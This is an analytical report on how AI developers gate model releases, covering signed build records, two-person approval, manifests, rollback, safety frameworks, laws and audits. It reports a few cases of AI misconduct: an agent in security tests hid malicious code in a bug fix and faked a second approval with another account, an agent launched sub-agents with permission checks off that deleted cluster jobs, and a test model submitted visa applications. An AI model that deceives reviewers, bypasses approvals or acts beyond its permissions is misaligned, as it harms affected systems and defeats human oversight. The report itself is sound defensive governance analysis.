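OpenAI's directors relied on Altman's word for what the joint safety board had approved. If each decision had had a signed electronic record, the directors could have checked it themselves, and release software could have rejected any model without a record of approval. Google already controls much of its ordinary software in roughly this way. Similar methods can block unapproved releases through normal channels, or at least ensure that somebody else sees them.

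### How Google keeps unreviewed programs off its servers

Google's servers run under Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines. Google has said that it starts more than 4 billion containers (programs packaged with the files they need) a week. That is too many for people to check one by one, so software called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks a program when somebody tries to start it.

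Google (2019) presented BAB as a defense against insider risk, which includes both malicious employees and outsiders using an employee's stolen password. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a process that normally works as follows:

1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
2. A locked-down build system turns the source code into a program. It also produces a signed record of the code, outside components and settings that went into the program.
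3. An engineer asks Borg to run the program under a service identity, the account that the program will use to reach data. Each service has a policy on which code and settings may use its identity.
4. Borg's central controller checks the program against the policy. If the program complies, the controller gives it a certificate that proves its identity to other services. If not, Borg does not start it.
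5. At least once a day, BAB checks the running programs against current policies and alerts the owners of any that don't comply.

The check in step 4 applies even to an engineer with permission to start programs for that service. Google therefore requires both permission and proof of approval, while the team that uploaded WizardLM-2 needed only permission. The check also stops honest mistakes. Google's *Deploy only what you trust* gives as examples a developer who accidentally puts a test version into live use and somebody in a hurry who bypasses the tests.

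Engineers can't get around BAB by quietly loosening its policies, because policy changes also need review, as do the settings engineers supply when they start a program. But BAB doesn't cover data that the program reads once it is running. In June 2025, a policy entry with blank fields, which was data of this kind, crashed Google Cloud.

During an outage, an engineer may have to run a repair that nobody has had time to review. BAB has an emergency override for this, which requires a written justification. BAB logs the request with a snapshot of the code and notifies both the team that owns the service and Google's central security team, so an employee can't use the override secretly. The daily check also looks for programs started this way. Engineers can also use the override if BAB itself breaks down and blocks everything, including its own repair.

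A service without sensitive data can have a looser policy or turn BAB off, and other services can opt out of the check at startup if they have a good enough reason. Google also uses alternative controls for machine learning code that engineers are rapidly revising, because human review before every run doesn't suit that work. AI developers do a lot of this work, so they would need good alternatives to such review.

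BAB controls what runs on Google's servers, but not what employees upload to a public site. A company that wants the same protection for publication has to move upload rights from individual employees to a release service, a program that publishes only what has the required approvals.

### Signed build records

Google put BAB's main ideas into an open standard, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which other companies can adopt. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above having no record at all:

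| Level | What the company needs | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how it built the package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

The signed record identifies the package by its hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. A common type has 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing one letter produces a completely different hash. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone who receives the package can recalculate its hash and compare it with the record. Version 1.2 of the SLSA standard also covers source code, and the second level of that part focuses on the code's history and provenance.

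Signatures and build records don't establish whether a package should be public. A perfect build record for the version of Claude Code that contained the source map would have shown only that Anthropic's own build system produced it. Signing helps prevent such leaks only if the release service also requires a signed result from an inspection of the finished package.

### Two people, and access that expires

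According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the company's model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

The benefit of a second approval depends on how many people have access. The table uses an assumed 1% annual chance that an attacker will take over any given employee's account.

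| Employees with access | Chance of getting at least one account | Chance of getting at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Cutting the number of employees from 50 to 10 helps about as much as requiring a second approval, and doing both helps far more. The figures depend on the assumption that the thefts are independent, which is optimistic because a single attack on the login system could expose every account.

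The rule also has to count approvals by person rather than by account. In late July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project that it took to be its target. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published by the security blog ai.rud.is, the agent hid the code in a genuine bug fix and then used a second account it controlled to fake an approval. Requiring approvers to touch a physical key makes this harder. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, which is reasonable as an extra check, but a model's approval should not count as the second signature on its own release.

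Anthropic doesn't promise that these controls will stop its most trusted staff. Its security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers, and defines them as anyone who has, or can request, temporary or standing access to systems that process weights. The two-party rule governs these people's access. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated the protections. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The rule probably still hinders rogue employees, because they have to persuade or trick a colleague.

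Expiring credentials limit the damage an intruder can do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts among ten controls on model weights. The first leaked xAI key still worked 59 days after GitGuardian's warning. A key that lasted an hour would probably have expired before anyone read that warning. With short-lived keys, programs need a way to fetch new ones automatically, and the company has to protect that mechanism too.

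Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it would take over 18 days, which gives staff a good chance of noticing. The limit works only because the weights are so large. The 57-megabyte source map from Claude Code would have taken 46 seconds to copy at the slower speed.

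### What a model approval should name

A model's name is a poor description of what a company has approved. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to ai.rud.is, so a hash of the weights could not tell them apart. Fable 5 is on general release with broader blocking filters, while only invited organizations can use Mythos 5.

The system prompt also matters. Anthropic found that this model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and addressed this largely by updating the claude.ai system prompt. A product that uses the model with a different prompt may lack that fix.

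An approval should therefore cover the whole combination. The design below is hypothetical, but it relies on methods that companies already use for other software. It lists four items in a single file, called a manifest:

| Item | What the manifest records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of each weights file | The evaluation team, whose test results name the same hashes |
| System prompt | A hash of the text for each product | The product team and a reviewer from another team |
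| Safeguard settings | The version and threshold of each filter, and all exemptions | The safeguards team |
| Access list | Which products, customers and staff may use the model, until when, and which networks it can reach | The security team |

Each signer has their own physical key, and nobody may sign for two items, so one stolen key or careless team isn't enough to approve a release. The person or committee responsible for the release then signs the hash of the whole manifest.

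Only the release service's account can make the model available to customers. The service recalculates every hash from the actual files, checks the signatures, and starts a staged rollout with 1% of users. It widens the rollout only if error rates and other agreed measures stay within their limits. The servers that run the model repeat the hash and signature checks whenever they start, and a daily check compares the manifest with what is running. The engineers who maintain the release service can't sign releases, and changing the service takes two of them.

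Suppose the product team rewrites one sentence of the system prompt the night before launch. The prompt's hash changes, the manifest no longer matches the signatures, and the release service stops. The company doesn't have to start again, because it can decide in advance what each change requires:

- New weights need all the tests and signatures again.
- A new system prompt needs the tests that depend on the prompt and new signatures from the product team and its outside reviewer.
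- A looser filter or a longer access list needs new signatures from both the safeguards team and the security team.
- One engineer on call can restore an earlier approved manifest.

For small changes, the person responsible for the release can let a deputy give the final signature. Engineers should restore a whole manifest, not just one item, so that an old prompt doesn't run with new weights.

A hash check is stricter than some testing practices that developers have accepted. OpenAI ran some tests of o3 on earlier checkpoints, which it called nearly identical to the final model. Nearly identical files have completely different hashes, so the release service would reject those results until somebody signed a statement that they still applied. Developers also often compress weights to make them cheaper to run, which creates a new file. The evaluation team would have to test that file or explain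 why testing it was unnecessary.

### A setting that turned off the filters

An incident at Anthropic is a good reason to put exemptions in the manifest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where people working for outside vendors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use disabled the filters and also turned off the logs of what they would have flagged.

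When Anthropic discovered this, it had another model search the transcripts. Staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely.

If the vendor platforms had needed their own manifest, someone would have had to sign off on running the model there without filters. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not covered these platforms as a source of risk, so staff might never have thought to write a manifest for them. The model's servers would therefore have to reject requests from any product or platform not on the access list. The log should also be separate from the safeguards, so that the record continues even if someone turns a safeguard off.

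Anthropic has since built parts of such a system. In August 2026, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described controls it was building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. By October, a prototype on its live service was checking whether answers came from a specific set of weights. Anthropic had also begun signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), which had caught one rare, harmless error. The prototype is close to the daily check in the manifest design, but it doesn't show staff which filters were on.

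### What a company can take back

The value of a check before release depends on how much the company can undo afterwards.

| What got out | What the company can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | Revoke it | Anything outsiders have already done with it |
| Hosted model | Restore the previous version | Answers users have read and actions the model has taken |
| Software package | Withdraw the version | Copies people have downloaded |
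| Model weights | Delete its own copy | Every other copy, which works indefinitely |

A company can revoke a key almost instantly, but only after somebody notices the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, but the access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it had included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

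Rolling back a hosted model takes longer; OpenAI took about a day to roll back its GPT-4o update. A rollback also can't stop distillation, in which an outsider collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make the other model noticeably better at high-risk tasks.

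A developer can do little once its model's weights spread. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a link on the web forum 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but programmers were soon running the model on ordinary laptops.

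Meta's access list controlled who received the LLaMA weights from Meta, but everyone on the list could pass them on. A hash would have helped people to recognize a leaked copy but not to retrieve it. The leak seems to have done little harm, since LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and in July 2023 Meta chose to publish the weights of its successor, Llama 2. A leak of a model that can break into well-defended networks would be much more serious.

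### Where the strictest gate belongs

Publishing weights makes most of the manifest unenforceable. Anyone who has them can replace the system prompt, remove the filters and share the model with people not on the access list. They can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Anthropic's safety policy acknowledges that such training may make it impossible for a model with public weights to pass the required red-team tests.

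The strictest gate belongs at the point where a copy of a powerful model's weights leaves the company's control, whether it goes to the public, a business partner or an employee's laptop. A fault that does the same harm every day would do about 240 times as much harm in weights that people use for two years as in a hosted model that the company fixes after three days. People tend to move on to newer models, so the real ratio may be smaller, but it would still be large.

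How strict the gate on a model's weights should be depends on what the model can do as well as on whether the company can recall them. Microsoft's researchers had good reason to share their image-recognition models freely, and outside scientists can study published models in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow.

AI agents need another strict gate before they get network access, even for a test, because switching an agent off doesn't undo an attack on somebody else's computers, such as the one on Hugging Face.

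For other changes to hosted models, a staged rollout and a fast rollback probably help more than requiring another signature. A company can also stage who gets access, as Anthropic did when it gave its early Mythos models to selected organizations and held back general release until Fable 5's safeguards were ready. A company can't stage the release of published weights this way, because it can't publish them to 1% of users first and watch the results.

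### Weak evidence, routine overrides and slower work

A release service can confirm that a test result exists, is for the right weights and has the right signature, but not that the test was good. The GPT-4o update would have passed because none of OpenAI's checks measured sycophancy. If software requires a result before every launch, some staff will probably look for the quickest way to produce one, as hospital staff could tick the boxes on a surgical checklist without doing the checks.

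Frequent overrides weaken the system. A company that makes 10,000 releases a week and overrides the check for 0.5% of them has 50 justifications to read. At 5% it has 500, and probably nobody reads most of them. Google doesn't say how often its engineers override BAB. A company can make each override expire after a day, report the total number to a senior manager, and block further overrides by a team that hasn't explained its last one. It can also omit the emergency override for exporting model weights, since publishing a model is unlikely to fix an outage.

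A bypass can also stay in use after the reason for it is gone. Ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which old instructions led an AI agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and staff discovered the deletion only because the jobs were missing. The company says that newer controls would very likely have prevented this.

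Outsiders can't easily judge how many such exceptions remain. In May 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Its August 2026 risk report again lists ten controls on weights, but the public version withholds caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six. There is a good reason to withhold these details, since they could help someone steal the weights.

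These systems also take time and staff, which is hardest on small teams. Google found BAB easier to introduce because most of its teams already shared one code repository, review process, build system and deployment system. A startup whose engineers all use different tools would have to standardize them first. A two-person rule can also stop work whenever the second person is unavailable. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, a share equal to about one person at a company of 20.

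Google recommends introducing such controls one at a time, for example by starting formal code reviews before enforcing them. A small team could begin by moving its publishing passwords from employees' laptops to a release service that requires a colleague's approval. This takes much less work than building a full manifest system and would make it much harder for anyone to publish alone.

Technical controls also slow large developers down. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error,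 while it strengthened its safeguards.

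## Rules and outside checks for frontier model releases

Software can block the release of an unapproved model, but people have to decide what a model must do to be approved. Developers of frontier models mostly set these rules themselves, in their safety frameworks. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on those frameworks, and the US government has persuaded developers to accept some outside checks.

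### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a deputy, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Main evidence | Tests of each model and its safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any much more capable new model | Tests of whether a model has reached set capability levels |
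| If rivals are less careful | May lower its requirements | Does not promise to pause alone | Said in 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on theirs |

OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 but does not seem to have replaced the 2025 version. The framework clearly lets the directors' safety committee halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds, but it is vaguer about how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

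Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, praises the April update for stricter security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But it calls the new governance section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

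Anthropic's rules are the most detailed on procedure. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a risk report, collect criticism from colleagues and send both to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The directors therefore normally learn of the decision after it has been made, but they receive the report and the internal criticism, not just an executive's account of them.

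The reports aren't timed to model releases. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between two reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and staff may have been using the model throughout that time.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

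Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy that came closer to blocking releases without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy the company would have had to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time.

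The February rewrite removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped and the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

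This is a reasonable argument against stopping indefinitely, but a weaker one against a delay of a few weeks, because a leading developer is unlikely to lose its place in that time. Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Any developer can make the same argument by citing its competitors, and if they all do, none of them has to stop.

OpenAI has a similar clause. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public announcement is probably the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can see whether it has happened.

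Anthropic also restricts this argument by requiring the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Requiring the most senior approval makes sense because this is the most tempting excuse, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would presumably be the first to judge whether the comparison had played a major role.

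The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and it has not yet matched those safeguards. Developers keep unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have evidence that good about every competitor.

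Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still pause voluntarily, and it has done so. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The rewrite evidently hasn't stopped Anthropic from holding models back, but the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and nobody outside can require evidence that the problem has been solved.

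### What the laws add

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report.

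SB 53 mostly governs documentation. It affects release decisions only by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. Releasing a certain kind of model without certain safeguards is therefore illegal under SB 53 only if the developer's framework says it won't do so. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

The law thus gives companies a reason to promise less. Vague clauses are harder to break than clear ones, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic handles SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, while its Frontier Governance Framework sets out how the company meets those requirements. A developer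 that breaks only the voluntary document could argue that it has broken no law. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover and less for larger ones. Bad publicity and the risk of a wider investigation are probably stronger deterrents.

New York's RAISE Act came close to regulating the release decision itself. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text closer to California's. The amended law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours,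 but it mainly regulates documentation.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may release a model only if its risks are within that level. The developer must also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

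| Rule | Does it reach the release decision? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only through the developer's own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Barely, since the amendments removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| EU code and AI Act | Yes, but the developer sets the acceptable level of risk first |

The EU code has already affected which risks OpenAI assesses. OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework sets tiers for harmful manipulation, along with cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code requires signatories to consider all four risks, even if a developer has dropped one from its own policy because it is hard to measure.

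### The government's review of GPT-5.6

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to PPC Land, set up voluntary reviews of certain frontier models before release. In January 2025 he had revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had placed reporting duties on developers. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026).

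The order lets developers give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no power to approve or block a launch. OpenAI therefore kept the final decision when the government reviewed GPT-5.6 before its July release. The release alone doesn't show whether the review changed the model or its safeguards, or whether the reviewers had reservations.

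Even so, such a review could be valuable. Thirty days is longer than most outside testers have had, and intelligence agencies know things about attack methods and foreign hackers that private testers don't. But an agency that specializes in cyberattacks is less likely to notice that a model misreports its work or helps with biological weapons. Developers also have a reason to keep the agencies happy, so a voluntary review may give officials more influence than the order suggests. Nobody has to record this influence, so outsiders can't easily monitor it.

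### The White House accord

Six companies made broader promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026 (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft is not among them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

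The accord had no deadlines until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies then agreed on:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

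The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against. This could be useful if the auditors criticize the drafts, but a company can also meet the first deadline just by signing a contract. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may find that a company fully complies with a very low standard.

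None of the accord's deadlines gives an auditor or a monitoring team the power to delay a release. The accord might still matter more than its wording suggests, because a company that has announced a safety team and an auditor will find it embarrassing to get rid of them, and Congress or a regulator could later make these arrangements compulsory.

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the government's AI task force has also told developers to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to an incident in which, by the State Department's account, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. A review at release would have come too late to prevent this incident or the break-in at Hugging Face.

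### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best recent example of an outside check is METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In a separate assessment on November 5, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

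Anthropic's policy has a threshold at roughly that point. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate further. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that an earlier version of the filing had said only that the company "may imminently meet" it. METR's work may have influenced the change, but the dates don't prove it.

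METR's work shows that an outsider with access to internal data can publicly correct a developer. The August report had already gone through internal criticism, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the report's assessment of misalignment risk. But colleagues and the company's own model are likely to share some of the company's blind spots.

The check also had serious limits. It came at least two months after the report, which covered models already in use, so it couldn't have affected their release. Anthropic asks its official external reviewers to comment within 30 days and hopes eventually to have their reviews before the board's, but it does not yet require this. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers accelerate. That may well be true, but the public can't see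 that evidence and has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

It is unclear what meeting the threshold now requires. Anthropic must commission an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed it. But the November filing relied on what the company expected from future models, and Zinner points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concludes that this model had not met the threshold. Both documents can be right, and if Anthropic counts only individual models, it could have met the threshold as a company without having to commission the review. It would be safer for the duty to begin when either the company or one of its models meets the threshold.

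### Which failures the rules would catch

| Failure | Closest rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended publication | Security requirements for model weights | Source code, drafts and internal documents |
| Side channels | The same, plus the accord's control standards | Most keys, sharing links and prompt edits |
| Skipped steps | SB 53's duty to follow the framework | Steps that aren't in the framework |
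| Exemptions | The EU code's list of risks | Triggers that developers define for themselves |
| Short testing | The EU code's guideline of 20 working days | Releases outside the EU |
| Overruling | Whistleblower protection | Leaders who are entitled to reject advice |

The laws do the least about accidents and side channels because they focus on catastrophic harm. Under SB 53 as enacted, even the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The leaks of Anthropic's source map and the first xAI key would not have qualified. A state agency has little reason to investigate every leaked file, but companies should report unauthorized access to weights before anyone is hurt, because they can't get the weights back.

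SB 53 works best against skipped steps, because a missing step is easy to prove and breaks the law if the company's framework requires it. Microsoft forgot to test WizardLM-2 for toxicity, but that probably wouldn't have broken the law, since frameworks about catastrophic risk don't usually cover toxic output. The flattering GPT-4o update would probably have been legal in all three places for a similar reason.

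Overruling a warning is harder to regulate, because somebody has to make the final decision and will sometimes be right to reject the warning. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer follows its framework, which may discourage a company from misleading the public about a review. But Sam Altman is alleged to have made false statements privately, to colleagues and directors, and a rule on public statements is unlikely to help there. Whistleblower protection is more useful in such cases, if the law covers the employee who knows the truth.

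### Internal audits and compliance reviews

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to the board. It checks whether the people who approve releases followed the rules, and does not approve releases itself. This independence would have helped OpenAI's directors, who apparently relied on Altman's account of the joint safety board's decisions.

Auditors can't re-examine everything, so they usually take a sample. The table shows the chance that a random sample includes at least one release with a skipped step.

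| Share of releases with a skipped step | 20 releases checked | 60 releases checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 26% |

Auditing a sample of releases can reveal repeated lapses but often misses rare ones. A company that releases only four frontier models a year should audit all of them and sample only prompt changes, packages and configuration files, which are more numerous.

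Critics object that audits encourage box-ticking. Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review about once a year but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer of that kind would probably have accepted Knight Capital's nine signatures unless they read the wording. Procedural reviews can still find real problems. In 2024, Anthropic checked its own first year under the policy and found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

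Anthropic responded to the lateness by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change may have been wise, but it also shows how a company can restore compliance by loosening the rule. Auditors should report changes to the rules as well as breaches.

Auditors can avoid much box-ticking by testing the approval process directly. They could pick a released model and trace its weights back to the sign-off, or ask an engineer to try to publish a harmless file without approval. They could also interview reviewers who had objected to a release and compare their accounts with what the directors had heard. These checks take more work than reading forms, but companies would find it harder to prepare misleading answers to them.

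A more serious objection is capture: a company chooses and pays its auditor, who may go easy on it to keep the contract. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers address this fairly well. Neither the reviewing organization nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, the organization's revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and the trust must approve the choice. The five commitments in the White House timetable include no such conditions, so even a weak auditor would satisfy them.

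Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could see a problem while there is still time to delay a release, which METR could not do with the August report. But people who work and eat lunch with the staff they assess may become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating the evaluators every year or so would reduce this risk, but it would mean repeatedly training new people.

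### Minimum testing periods

If the law required at least, say, 20 working days of testing, a company whose development ran late would have to delay the launch instead of shortening the tests.

The testing period should begin when testers receive the version that the developer intends to release. If it began when they received any version, the developer could hand over an early one and keep training. If the developer changes the model after the period begins, testers could have a shorter period, perhaps five days, to repeat the tests that the change might affect. Rollbacks and urgent security fixes need an exemption, but developers should report them afterwards so that they don't routinely label changes as urgent.

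A company could wait 20 days and do very little testing, or give testers only a version with its filters still on. A rule that sets a minimum testing period should therefore also set the minimum access testers get. Apollo's unfinished assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that some questions need more than 20 days, so testers should be able to ask for an extension.

Release checks cause delays. A model that finds software flaws or helps scientists does no good until it is released, and a rival may launch first. The harm is limited, because a developer can test one model while developing the next. It could still release four models a year, each about four weeks later. Investors may also mind less than companies fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped when it announced the pause. This is only one case, and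 investors may have been reacting to something else, but it doesn't fit the idea that they always punish caution.

### A safety officer who can stop a launch

Some proposals would give a single officer the power to stop a launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes close to having this power. The officer approves deployment decisions and makes the final determination jointly with the chief executive, but the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and interprets it, so the person who approves a launch can also decide which rules apply to it. It would be better to have someone else settle disputed interpretations, and to publish the answer before the launch.

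The officer's instructions matter because a company may not bear all the damage from an accident. Suppose a month's delay costs the company $100 million and makes a $5 billion accident less likely. If the company would pay for all the damage, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an accident by more than 2 percentage points. If outsiders would bear 90% of the damage, the company would lose only $500 million, so the delay would have to cut the chance by more than 20 points to be worthwhile for the company. An officer whose job is to protect the company would therefore approve many launches that are bad for everyone else. OpenAI's safety committee is better placed to avoid this, since its members are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety.

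An officer also has to be willing to say no, and one whom the chief executive can fire has a strong reason not to. Companies could let only the board dismiss the officer and pay the officer no bonus tied to releases. They could also require the officer's signature before a launch, so that the officer can block it by not signing. An officer who signs many routine releases may start approving them without thinking, so companies should require the signature only for major releases, copies of weights leaving the company, and AI agents getting network access.

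One person with a veto might be overcautious or use it in an office feud, so a time limit would help. The officer could stop a launch for two weeks by giving written reasons, and a board committee would then have to confirm or lift the stop. If the committee lifted it, the reasons would stay on record so that an auditor could later compare them with what happened and see whether the officer tended to be too cautious or the committee too eager.

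### Unequal burdens

All these measures cost small developers proportionally more. A $5 million audit is 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies may therefore support audits partly because they can afford them. Revenue thresholds like California's are a simple solution, but they exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. A threshold based on capability would cover that company, but somebody would first have to test its model.

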